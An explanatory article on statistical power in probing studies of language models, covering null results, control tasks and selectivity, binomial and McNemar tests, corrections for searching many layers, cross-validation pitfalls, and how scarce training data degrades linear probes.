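# Small sample sizes in probing studies of language models: statistical power and the meaning of a null result

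## What does a probing experiment test, and what is a null result?

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher runs a trained network on a set of inputs, records its states, and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict some property of each input from those states alone. If the probe predicts the property above chance on new inputs, the property is decodable. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov names two studies from 2015 as perhaps the earliest probing studies. In both, researchers trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Researchers have since probed a wide range of models.

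A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one because the property may be missing from the model's states, or the study may have tested too few inputs to detect it.

### Hidden states, layers and positions

Nearly all modern language models are Transformers. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the most common variant as a deep network that learns by predicting the next word of a text from the words before it. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token position has a hidden state (also called an activation), a list of numbers, often thousands long, that feeds the next layer. A word's state depends on its context, so "bank" has different states in sentences about rivers and money. In a model that predicts the next word, the state at each position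 can reflect only the text up to that point.

Each hidden state belongs to a particular layer and token position, and a probing result holds for the layer and position from which the researcher took the states.

### The steps of a probing experiment

In the preprint *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether a language model distinguishes the colours an object has in two settings, such as reality and a painting. They recorded the model's state at the object's last mention and trained separate probes at each layer for the real colour and the painted one. There were 240 items and four possible colours, so chance was 25%. At the best layer of Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 36 layers, the probes identified the real colour in 96% of unseen items and the painted colour in 94%. These accuracies are so far above chance that the number of items is not a concern.

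A smaller, invented study of the same kind uses two colours instead of four. The researcher first writes the items and their labels. One item reads "In reality, the girl is green. In the painting, the girl is blue." and ends with the neutral sentence "Consider the girl." Every item uses blue and green, and the label is the colour in the painting. For each item, one coin toss decides which colour goes in the painting, and a second decides which scene comes first. Without the second toss, a probe could score well by detecting the last colour mentioned, with no information about which scene it belongs to.

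The researcher then runs the model on every item and records one hidden state per item, at a layer chosen in advance and at the final "girl". The first "girl" would be too early, because the model has not yet processed the second sentence at that point.

Next, the researcher trains a linear probe on part of the items. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, write such a probe as softmax(W(h − h̄) + b), where h is the hidden state, h̄ is the average hidden state over the training items, and W and b are the weights the probe learns. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. With two colours, this amounts to taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and predicting "blue" if the sum is above a threshold and "green" if it is below. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the language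 model's.

The last step is to score the probe on items it was not trained on, since a probe with enough weights can fit its training labels whether or not the states carry the property. Steele and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split the items into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once. In the invented study, the researcher instead sets 20 items aside, and the probe labels 14 of them correctly. Its held-out accuracy is 70%, while blind guessing would average 50%.

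The chance level is easy to determine here because a coin toss set the labels, but it can be harder. In *Before the Choice*, a single-author preprint, Sion (2026) tested whether a model's states reveal a path that the model did not choose, using pairs of small symbolic worlds with opposite correct answers. Sion first counted a pair as a success when the probe got both worlds right, and set chance at 25%, as for two independent coin tosses. But a probe that always gives the two worlds different answers will get both right half the time by luck. Simulations showed that chance could reach 50% on this measure, so before recording any states for that test, Sion switched to scoring each world separately against 50%.

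### Control tasks and selectivity

Beating chance still leaves a doubt about the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a high score reflects structure in the representation or a probe that has learned the task by itself. To separate the two they built control tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, for instance, the probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags. For the control version Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that common tags stayed common, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with such labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its state and memorising the tag that goes with it. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

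selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on states from ELMo, a 2018 language model, reached 97.2% accuracy on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one learned random tags almost as well as real ones. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

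Researchers still use this measure. Wang and colleagues define decodability as selectivity, so a property has to meet a higher standard than chance to count as decodable. But the gap between the real and control scores depends on how researchers build the control, and practice varies. *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses selectivity against permuted labels as its main outcome. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), the labels follow a sequence of steps, and the control shuffles these label sequences between inputs. On a task with two possible answers, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This shuffling leaves the probe nothing to memorise that would help on new inputs, so subtracting the control score is close to subtracting chance. Hewitt and Liang's control is more demanding because the same words recur in the test set, so a probe can raise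 its control score by memorising them.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for probes that predict whether transplanting a given state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants succeed more often with states from early in the reasoning. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by decoding position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Selectivity against the first control measures what a probe decodes beyond position, and selectivity against the second measures whether it can separate states that transplant successfully from those that don't at a fixed position.

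Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. The painting study has this problem because its label applies to the whole item. The researcher could give each noun (girl, cup, house) a fixed random colour, provided that the nouns in the test items also occur in training. That would measure how well the probe can do by recognising nouns, but not whether it mixes up the painting and reality.

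A control can determine whether a probing result counts as positive or null. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether nonlinear probes could read an object's colour from six models. On raw scores alone, colour would have counted as decodable in all six. But on the base version of Llama, the real probe scored 0.824 and the control probe scored 0.882. The control also matched or beat the real probe on the other five models, so all six apparent positives became nulls.

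### Three comparisons called "selective"

A probe that reads a correlate of the target property will also score higher on the real labels than on random ones, because the correlate goes with only the real labels. High selectivity against random labels therefore doesn't show that the representation encodes the target itself, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats it as a sign of this. For this reason, some researchers use "selective" for a different comparison, between the target and a competing property, or nuisance.

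*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a toy case to show why accuracy cannot settle that comparison. The target T and the nuisance N are each 0 or 1, and the two scores are s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, s₂ is 1 or 1.5 for inputs with the target and 0 or 0.5 for inputs without it. Both scores therefore separate the classes perfectly, even though s₂ also changes with the nuisance.

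Klein then looked for the same thing in real probes. In one setting, the target was a restaurant reviewer's opinion of the service and the nuisance was the opinion of the food, and the two agreed in 90% of the training texts. Klein tested the probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best one's on reviews in which only the opinion of the food had changed. On Qwen2.5-7B, the "service" score moved by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe. When food and service were uncorrelated in training, the shift for the near-best probes fell to between 2% and 28%. This is a single-author preprint, and its automated judges accepted only 41% of the restaurant edits as clean. The ranking of probes was similar whether or not the rejected edits were excluded.

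Steele and colleagues ran a comparison of this type on scenes with two objects. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe at the target object's position decoded the target's colours only 7 points better than the other object's colours, and this advantage fell to roughly zero after about 16 sentences of filler. Colours were easy to decode at that position, but it was barely possible to decode which object they belonged to. A study that compared its probe only with chance would have missed this difference.

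"Selective" can also mean that a property is more decodable in one condition than in another. For example, a researcher might compare colours in paintings with colours in dreams, or colours in the latest sentence with colours further back. The researcher has to test the difference between the two accuracies directly. Finding that a probe performs significantly above chance on paintings but not on dreams does not establish a difference, because the two accuracies may be close together, on either side of the significance threshold.

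A claim of selective decodability is therefore incomplete without a stated comparison. The same probe can perform far above chance but only as well as its control, and can depend heavily on a nuisance variable, so it can give a positive result on one question and a null result on another.

### Testing 14 out of 20

To test any of these questions statistically, the researcher states a null hypothesis, which is the claim they try to reject. For the painting probe, the null hypothesis is that the true accuracy on new items is 50%. For a comparison of labels, properties or conditions, it is that the true difference is zero.

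The p-value is the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Under the null hypothesis, each of the probe's 20 answers is a fair coin toss, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Of these, 60,460 contain 14 or more right answers, which gives p = 60,460 / 1,048,576 = 0.058. This p-value is one-sided because only accuracy above 50% counts as evidence of decoding. A two-sided test would also count results equally far below 50%, doubling the p-value to 0.115.

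Before the test the researcher also fixes a significance level, by convention 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis if p is no higher than that. The painting probe's score of 14 out of 20 is a null result because its p-value, 0.058, is just above that level. With one more right answer, p would have been 0.021 and the researcher would have rejected the null hypothesis.

A test of this kind can produce a false positive, by rejecting a true null hypothesis, or a false negative, by failing to reject a false one. The significance level caps the false positive rate. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when an effect of a stated size exists, or one minus the false negative rate for that effect. It can be calculated only for a stated effect, since a test that would almost always detect a probe with 95% true accuracy may usually miss one with 65%. The minimum detectable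 effect is the smallest true effect that a design will detect with a stated power, usually 80%.

A null result is a test that did not reject its null hypothesis. Some early probing researchers also took it as evidence that the model lacked the information. Belinkov quotes Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who wrote in 2018 that "low accuracy suggests this information is not represented in the hidden state". In Sion's final test on paired worlds, the probe scored 52.1% (p = 0.18, 141 families of worlds), but Sion more cautiously declines to conclude that the model lacks a representation of the unchosen path. To choose between these readings for the painting probe, we first need to know how often a 20-item test would produce fewer than 15 right answers even if the colour were represented.

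## How does the number of test items limit what a probe can detect?

Suppose the painting probe's true accuracy is 70%, meaning that it would label 70% of an endless supply of new items correctly. On a test of 20 items, it will get fewer than 15 right, and so produce a null result, 58% of the time. Even 14 out of 20, which matches its true accuracy, is a null result. A probe with a true accuracy of 65% produces a null result 75% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 80% still does so 20% of the time.

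### The power of a binomial test

These percentages come from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of heads in a series of independent tosses of a possibly biased coin. Once training ends, the probe no longer changes. If the researcher draws the test items independently, the probe has the same probability q of labelling each one correctly, and q is its true accuracy. The probability of exactly k right answers out of n is

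P(X = k) = C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right.

The researcher first sets q to 0.5 and finds the lowest score that guessing would reach or exceed no more than 5% of the time. With 20 items, this cut-off is 15. The researcher then sets q to the true accuracy of interest and adds up the probabilities of all scores at or above the cut-off to get the power. For a true accuracy of 0.70, the probabilities of 15 through 20 right answers are 0.179, 0.130, 0.072, 0.028, 0.007 and 0.001, so the power is about 0.42.

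The table gives the same calculation for larger tests, all at a one-sided 5% significance level. The last column gives the minimum detectable effect as a true accuracy.

| Test items | Right answers needed | Power at 0.60 | Power at 0.65 | Power at 0.70 | Power at 0.80 | True accuracy detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 (75%) | 13% | 25% | 42% | 80% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 32 (64%) | 34% | 62% | 86% | over 99% | 0.69 |
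| 100 | 59 (59%) | 62% | 91% | 99% | over 99% | 0.63 |
| 200 | 113 (56.5%) | 86% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.59 |

The minimum detectable effect shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many items. Even with 200 items, a test has only 36% power to detect a true accuracy of 55%.

Power doesn't rise steadily as items are added, because a score has to be a whole number. The 20-item test has a nominal false positive rate of 5% but an actual rate of 2.1%, because it needs a cut-off of 15; a cut-off of 14 would push the rate above 5%. With 18 items, the cut-off is 13, the actual false positive rate is 4.8%, and the power at 0.70 is 53%. The 18-item test is therefore more powerful, although it also produces more false positives.

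A low-powered test also inflates the positive results it produces. If a probe's true accuracy is 70%, it must score above that by chance to reach the 15 out of 20 needed for significance, and the scores that reach this threshold average 80%. A reader who sees only the significant results will overestimate how decodable the property is.

The table takes the trained probe as given. Too few training items can lower the true accuracy itself, which reduces power further.

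### Why a difference costs more than a departure from chance

Selective claims need more items because the researcher has to estimate two accuracies and compare them. The calculations below use two-sided tests because either condition could have the higher accuracy.

The usual approximation for the number of items needed to tell 0.70 from a known chance level of 0.50 is

n ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.2]² ≈ 47

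The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% level, the 0.84 to 80% power, and the 0.2 is the difference to detect. Now suppose that the researcher wants to show that a colour is more decodable in paintings, where the true accuracy is 0.70, than in dreams, where it is 0.50. The number of items needed in each condition is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.2² ≈ 90

That makes 180 items in total, nearly four times as many as the test against chance requires. The sampling error of the second accuracy roughly doubles the variance, so each of the two conditions needs about twice as many items.

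This example also makes the difference relatively easy to detect, because the property is completely absent in dreams. If the true accuracies were 0.80 in paintings and 0.70 in dreams, the researcher would need about 290 items in each condition. Far fewer items would be enough to distinguish each accuracy from chance, so a study can be large enough to show that a property is decodable in both conditions but far too small to compare the two accuracies.

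### Significant in one condition but not in the other

Researchers sometimes avoid this problem by testing each condition against chance and comparing which results are significant. Suppose the probe gets 15 out of 20 right on paintings (p = 0.021) and 14 out of 20 right on dreams (p = 0.058). A report that the colour is "decodable in paintings but not in dreams" would rest on a difference of one item.

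Small studies often produce this pattern even when the two conditions do not differ. If the true accuracy is 70% in both, each 20-item test has a 42% chance of rejecting the null hypothesis. The probability that exactly one test rejects it, which would look like a selective effect, is 2 × 0.416 × 0.584, or 49%. With 100 items in each condition, this probability falls to about 1%.

Results from a software study illustrate the mistake. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared several versions of an AI code-review system on eight files, each with a planted defect. Each version reviewed every file three times, giving 24 runs per version. The basic version reviewed the code once and found the defect in 14 runs. Two other versions added a second pass, in which the reviewing models revised their findings. When each model could see another model's findings before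 revising, the system found the defect in 18 runs, and when it could not, the system found the defect in 22.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for comparing two proportions, gave p = 0.017 for 22 against 14 and p = 0.359 for 18 against 14. The direct comparison of 22 with 18 gave p = 0.245, so the data don't establish that a second pass helps more when the models can't see each other's findings. The p-value of 0.017 also assumes that three runs on one file are independent. When Kwon treated the file as the unit, it rose to 0.0625.

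### Comparing two probes on the same items

When a researcher scores two probes on the same items, such as one trained on real labels and one on control labels, the scores are paired. A test for separate groups ignores this pairing and can have less power as a result. McNemar's test uses the pairing by counting how often each probe is right when the other is wrong.

When a real probe and a control probe are tested on the same n items, only the items on which they disagree affect the difference between their scores, because an item that both get right or both get wrong changes the two scores equally. Let b be the number of items that only the real probe gets right and c the number that only the control probe gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If the two probes have the same true accuracy, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so b has the same distribution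 as the number of heads in b + c fair coin tosses. The exact version of McNemar's test is therefore a binomial test on the disagreements.

The table shows two invented studies with 50 items each. In both, the real probe gets 35 items right (70%) and the control probe gets 25 right (50%), so selectivity is 20 points.

| | Study with 14 disagreements | Study with 26 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both probes right | 23 | 17 |
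| Only the real probe right | 12 | 18 |
| Only the control probe right | 2 | 8 |
| Both probes wrong | 13 | 7 |
| Two-sided p-value | 0.013 | 0.076 |

The accuracies are identical, but only the first study rejects the null hypothesis, because a split of 12 to 2 is less likely to arise by chance than one of 18 to 8. Readers cannot calculate the p-value from the two accuracies alone, so a paper that reports selectivity should also report b and c.

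The number of items needed also depends on how often the probes disagree. If the two probes' errors are unrelated, they disagree on half the items, and a study needs about 96 items to detect this 20-point difference with 80% power. If they disagree on only 28%, as in the first study, about 53 items are enough.

The test cannot give a p-value below 5% with fewer than six disagreements. If five items separate the probes and all five favour the real one, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, whether the study has 20 items or 2,000. This limit affected Kwon's comparison of code-review results before and after the second pass of the same run. In one version, the second pass found the defect in three more runs and lost it in none, which gave p = 0.25 despite the 24 pairs. In the other, it found the defect in two more and lost it in none, which gave p = 0.50.

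### The cost of searching layers

Researchers who don't know which layer might carry a property often probe every layer and report the best score. Each additional layer makes a high score by chance more likely. If none of a model's 32 layers carries the colour and their scores are independent, at least one layer will score at least 15 out of 20 in 49% of studies.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 32 layers, each test has to reach p ≤ 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Sixteen correct answers out of 20 give p = 0.0059 and 17 give p = 0.0013, so the cut-off rises from 15 to 17. At a layer where the true accuracy is 0.70, power falls from 42% to 11%. If the property is decodable at several layers, at least one is more likely to pass, but a null result across all 32 layers is still weak evidence that the property is absent.

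Searching across layers reduces power much less in a larger study. With 100 items, the Bonferroni cut-off for 32 layers is 66 correct answers, and power at a true accuracy of 0.70 is 84%, down from 99% without the correction. A researcher with only 20 items can avoid the loss by choosing one layer in advance or by using a separate set of items to choose it.

The Bonferroni correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated, as they usually are for neighbouring layers. Each layer of a Transformer modifies the output of the previous one, so probes on adjacent layers tend to get the same items right and wrong. At the same threshold, testing 32 such layers is therefore less likely to produce at least one false positive than running 32 independent tests.

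A maximum-statistic permutation test takes this correlation into account:

1. The researcher shuffles the labels among the items, which breaks any link between the labels and the hidden states.
2. Using the same shuffled labels for every layer, the researcher trains and scores all 32 probes again and records only the highest accuracy.
3. The researcher repeats this with many different shuffles, perhaps 1,000, to learn how high the best layer scores by chance.
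4. A layer counts as significant if its accuracy with the real labels exceeds 95% of those highest scores.

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlation between layers. If all 32 layers gave identical answers, the best score would equal the score of any single layer, and the cut-off in the 20-item study would stay at roughly 15. If the layers were independent, the cut-off would be roughly 17. Real models fall between these two cases. With a cut-off of 16, the power to detect a true accuracy of 0.70 would be 24%, about twice the power with the Bonferroni correction.

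Neuroscientists use this method when they search for information at many moments or in many parts of the brain. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex* shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each participant and corrected the p-values using the maximum accuracy across all tests.

Researchers can also search over choices other than the layer. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated datasets with no difference between the two classes and chose each classifier's settings by cross-validated error. That error was a biased estimate of the error on new data, because the selection favoured settings that scored well by chance. They also tested nested cross-validation, in which an inner round chooses the settings and an outer round scores them on items not used to choose them. A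 probing study can use the same procedure to choose a layer.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can matter even when there are only a few. Kwon made four, three between versions of the code-review system and one with a separate tool, and correcting for just those four raised the smallest p-value from 0.017 to 0.068.

### The smallest possible p-value is not the power

Every test on a finite set of items has a smallest possible p-value. This is the test's resolution, which researchers can mistake for its power. Kwon compared two versions on eight files by taking the difference in their scores on each file and calculating how often random flips of the signs would produce a total at least as large. Eight files give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078. Kwon's draft mistakenly called this "a statement of power", and Kwon corrected the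 error in the paper.

Kwon would get a p-value of 0.0078 if one version won on all eight files. That figure isn't the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a real difference, and Kwon had to assume an effect size to calculate power. Suppose the better version wins on each file with some fixed probability and otherwise ties. A sign test, which counts only wins and losses, then needs at least six wins for a p-value below 5%. The power is 14.5% if the probability of a win is 0.5, 55% if it is 0.7, and about 80% if it is 0.8. With eight files, the test can produce a p-value far below 5%, but it will usually miss a moderate advantage.

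If the probe gets every item right on the 20-item test, the one-sided p-value is 1/1,048,576, about one in a million. But the same test has only 42% power when the probe's true accuracy is 0.70.

Resolution limits power when the smallest possible p-value is above the significance level, because the test can then never reject. This can happen in a permutation test with too few shuffles. For example, 99 shuffles give a smallest possible p-value of 1/100, but a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers lowers the significance level for each layer from 0.05 to about 0.0016. No probe can pass that test, however accurate it is, and at least 639 shuffles are needed to make a rejection possible. Further shuffles make the p-value more precise, but they don't add information about how the probe performs on new items.

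### Evidence from brain decoding

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer than language model researchers have. In brain decoding, they train a classifier on recordings of brain activity to predict what a person saw or did, often with fewer than 100 examples.

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, measured how accurate classifiers could appear on data with no signal. They generated 100 datasets of random noise, randomly divided each into two or four classes, and varied the number of samples from 24 to 500. They then trained three common types of classifier and scored them with ten-fold cross-validation. With fewer than 100 samples, accuracy reached as high as 70% for two classes and 50% for four. Using five folds instead of ten, or repeating the cross-validation up to 20 times, made little difference. Testing on one sample at a time made the scores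 more variable.

They also tested real recordings from eight people, taken before a stimulus appeared and so containing no information about it. Accuracy was again furthest from chance with few trials.

Chance alone can produce accuracies of 70% in sets this small. A classifier that guesses at random on 24 samples will get at least 17 right, or 71%, about 3% of the time. The experiment is about false positives, but it also shows why small tests have low power. A cut-off high enough to exclude most lucky scores from noise also excludes many scores from real but modest effects.

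Combrisson and Jerbi published a table of significance cut-offs for different sample sizes, which is easy to misread by one item. For 20 samples, two classes and a 5% level, the table lists 70%, but a score has to exceed that value because 14 out of 20 falls just short of significance. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories* uses the table correctly for 200 trials, requiring accuracy above 56%, or at least 113 right answers.

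Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured the error in the other direction, starting from classifiers that really did work. He simulated two classes that a linear classifier could separate with 75% accuracy, estimated that accuracy by cross-validation, and compared the estimate with the classifier's accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Combining these simulations with results from real brain data, he gave the following error ranges, which cover the middle 90% of cases:

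| Samples | Typical error of the cross-validated accuracy |
|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 300 | ±6 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

With 30 samples, a classifier that is right 75% of the time could easily score 60%, which is not significantly above chance. Published studies are usually larger, but many still have wide error ranges. Varoquaux collected sample sizes from 642 studies, mainly from earlier reviews, and found a median of 89. Even 100 samples give an error of about ±10 points.

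He also showed that trying many analyses inflates the best score more when the sample is small. He took recordings of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that the expected accuracy was 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard versions of the analysis. With all 12 sessions, the scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions the highest score was 57%, and with four it was 71%. A researcher who tried every version on four sessions and reported only the best would have had an impressive result even though there was no real effect.

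In the published studies that Varoquaux reviewed, smaller samples generally went with higher reported accuracies. This would be expected if journals mostly publish significant results, because a small study has to overestimate a modest effect to reach significance. Varoquaux notes that the pattern could also arise because larger studies include more varied patients, which makes decoding harder. His data cannot separate the two explanations.

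### Why cross-validated scores do not follow the binomial

With 100 samples, the binomial distribution would give an error range of ±7 points, compared with the ±10 that Varoquaux found for cross-validation. A cross-validated score from 100 samples is therefore about as precise as a score from 50 independent test items. The power table above assumes one fixed probe and a separate test set, and cross-validation differs from that setup in two ways.

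First, five-fold cross-validation trains five probes on different subsets of the items, and each probe has its own true accuracy. Their average score varies with which items happen to be used for training as well as testing, but the binomial distribution accounts only for the variation from the test items.

Second, the answers are not independent. Any two of the five probes share three-quarters of their training items, so an unusual item can cause several probes to make the same mistakes. Each item also serves as a test item for one probe and a training item for the other four. A standard error calculated from the spread of the five fold scores does not account for this overlap. In Varoquaux's simulations, error ranges calculated this way were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted his simulation to a different measure of classifier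 performance and also found that the error bars were often too narrow.

The dependence can even push scores below chance. Suppose a dataset has ten blue and ten green items, and the researcher leaves out one item at a time for testing. When the test item is blue, the training set has nine blue items and ten green ones. A probe that finds no useful information in the hidden states may predict the more common label, which is green. When the test item is green, it predicts blue. It then gets all 20 items wrong, while random guessing would get about half of them right. Real probes are rarely this extreme, but Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, describe below-chance accuracies in data with few samples and weak effects. A probe could therefore score 50% or lower even when the hidden states contain a weak trace of the property.

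A binomial test on cross-validated scores can therefore understate or overstate significance. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* reports a simulation with 1,000 datasets that contained no effect. A binomial test that counted the 15 test sets as 15 coin tosses rejected the null hypothesis in none of the datasets. A one-sided test on 15 real coin tosses would have rejected it in about 18. But when the researchers tested each block of data ten times and counted every repetition as a separate toss, the test greatly overstated significance. Such repetitions are correlated, so they don't add independent items.

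The usual solution is to replace the binomial test with a permutation test that repeats the whole cross-validation for every shuffle of the labels. The shuffled scores then come from the same overlapping training sets as the real score. *MVPA 7*, a set of teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, recommends a permutation test when a study uses cross-validation and a binomial test when it doesn't. The choice matters most in small studies. On Combrisson and Jerbi's noise data, the permutation cut-offs were slightly stricter than the binomial ones at small sample sizes, and the gap soon disappeared as the samples grew.

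A permutation test keeps the false positive rate near its stated level if the items are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. It doesn't measure how often the study would miss a real effect. To estimate that rate for a cross-validated probe, the researcher has to simulate hidden states that carry the property at a chosen strength, run the whole procedure on many such datasets, and count how often it fails to reject the null hypothesis.

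## What does a shortage of training items do to the probe itself?

The power calculations so far took the probe's true accuracy as given, but that accuracy depends on how many items the researcher trains the probe on. The best possible linear probe of a hidden state might label 90% of new items correctly, while one trained on only 100 items labels 60% correctly. On a 20-item test, the best probe would produce a null result about 1% of the time and the poorly trained one 87% of the time. A larger test set would give a more precise estimate of the second probe's accuracy but wouldn't improve it.

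### Why a perfect training score means nothing

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a linear probe divides that space with a flat boundary. In two dimensions the boundary is a line. Three points that don't lie on one line can be coloured blue or green in eight ways, and for each way there is a line that separates the colours. Four points can be coloured in 16 ways, and a line can separate the colours in at most 14 of them. No line works, for example, when the points are the corners of a square, with one opposite pair blue and the other green.

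The same reasoning works in higher dimensions. A probe on p-dimensional states has p weights and a threshold, so it has p + 1 numbers to adjust. To fit n items exactly, it has to solve n equations of the form

w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ

where hᵢ is the state for item i and yᵢ is 1 for blue and −1 for green. If n is no larger than p + 1 and the points are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), these equations have a solution whatever the labels are. With 100 items and 4,096 dimensions, a probe can therefore fit all 2¹⁰⁰ possible labellings. It will score 100% on its training items with the real labels, and also with labels from a coin toss.

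Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that half of all two-class labellings of n points in p dimensions are still linearly separable when n = 2(p + 1), which is 8,194 items for 4,096 dimensions. Training accuracy is therefore uninformative even in studies much larger than most probing studies.

Separable training sets are common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, a preprint about training better linear probes, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 28 layers on each of six datasets. In 152 of the 168 layer-dataset pairs, a linear classifier labelled every training item correctly. They treat this count as a rough diagnostic because some training runs didn't converge.

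### How missing items lower the true accuracy

When many boundaries fit the training items, most of them point partly in the wrong direction. A simple model shows how much this reduces accuracy. Suppose each state is a signal plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The signal is μ for blue items and −μ for green ones. The researcher trains a difference-of-means probe, whose weights are the average blue state minus the average green state.

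With n training items, half of each colour, half of that difference equals μ plus an error. The error has a variance of 1/n in each of the p directions, so its squared length is about p/n. If m is the length of μ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the probe's true accuracy is approximately

accuracy ≈ Φ( m² / √(m² + p/n) )

As n grows, p/n shrinks to zero and the accuracy approaches Φ(m), the best that any probe could achieve. In the table, that limit is 90%.

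| Training items | True accuracy with noise in all 4,096 directions | True accuracy with noise in only 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 84% |
| 400 | 68% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 89% |
| 4,000 | 84% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 87% | 90% |

The last column is there because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the problem easier than you would expect from the full dimension. The size of this effect depends on the model, the layer and the property, and a researcher with 100 items usually doesn't know it.

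A shortage of training items degrades the direction of a probe's weights more than its accuracy. In the hardest case in the table, two probes trained on separate sets of 100 items would each be 60% accurate, but the cosine similarity of their weights would be only about 0.04. The two sets of weights would be almost perpendicular, so a researcher could learn little from either probe about where in the state the property lies.

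### Regularisation and the difference of means

Most researchers use logistic regression instead of a difference of means. On separable data, logistic regression without any constraint has no finite solution. Once a boundary separates the training items, multiplying all the weights by a larger number always lowers the training loss a little further. Regularisation prevents this by penalising large weights. The ridge penalty, which Gao and colleagues use, changes the quantity that training minimises to

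average logistic loss + (λ/2) · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. With a small λ, the probe fits the accidents of its training items. As λ grows, the direction of the weights approaches the difference of means. That probe is hard to mislead with a few odd items, but it ignores correlations between the numbers in the hidden state, which a logistic probe can use to cancel noise if it has enough items to learn them.

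Without a penalty, adding items can make a probe worse. A least-squares probe, for example, fits the labels 1 and −1 by minimising squared error. When it has far fewer items than weights, many solutions fit exactly, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest weights. When the numbers of items and weights are about equal, there is essentially one exact fit, which may need very large weights to reproduce the noise. Accuracy on new items can then fall towards chance before it recovers with more data. Statisticians call this pattern double descent. A researcher with 4,096-dimensional states could in principle get a worse probe from 4,000 items than from 1,000, although a well-chosen penalty removes most of this drop in accuracy.

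Gao and colleagues measured how the choice of penalty affects probe accuracy on real model states. They trained probes on six instruction-tuned models and six datasets of human-written text, with five random splits of each dataset. Their method, RAPTOR, tries 100 values of λ, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, and retrains the probe on the training and validation items together. They compared it with a difference-of-means probe and with logistic regression at a fixed λ equivalent to scikit-learn's default. At the layer that did best in validation, average test accuracy was 86.6% for the tuned probe, 83.6% for the fixed penalty and 82.7% for the difference of means. A more complicated nonlinear method reached 86.4%.

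The gaps were larger on harder properties. On a hate-speech dataset with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logistic probe scored 68.3% with the fixed penalty and 75.9% with the tuned one, using the same states and items. The difference of means scored 70.2%, better than the logistic probe with the fixed penalty. Such a gap matters in a small study because, in a 100-item test, a rise in true accuracy from 60% to 65% raises power from 62% to 91%.

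When items are scarce, tuning is harder to accommodate because validation takes items that could be used for training or testing. Gao and colleagues used 16% of each dataset for validation. In a study of 100 items, that would leave 16 for choosing among 100 penalties, and the choice would depend largely on luck.

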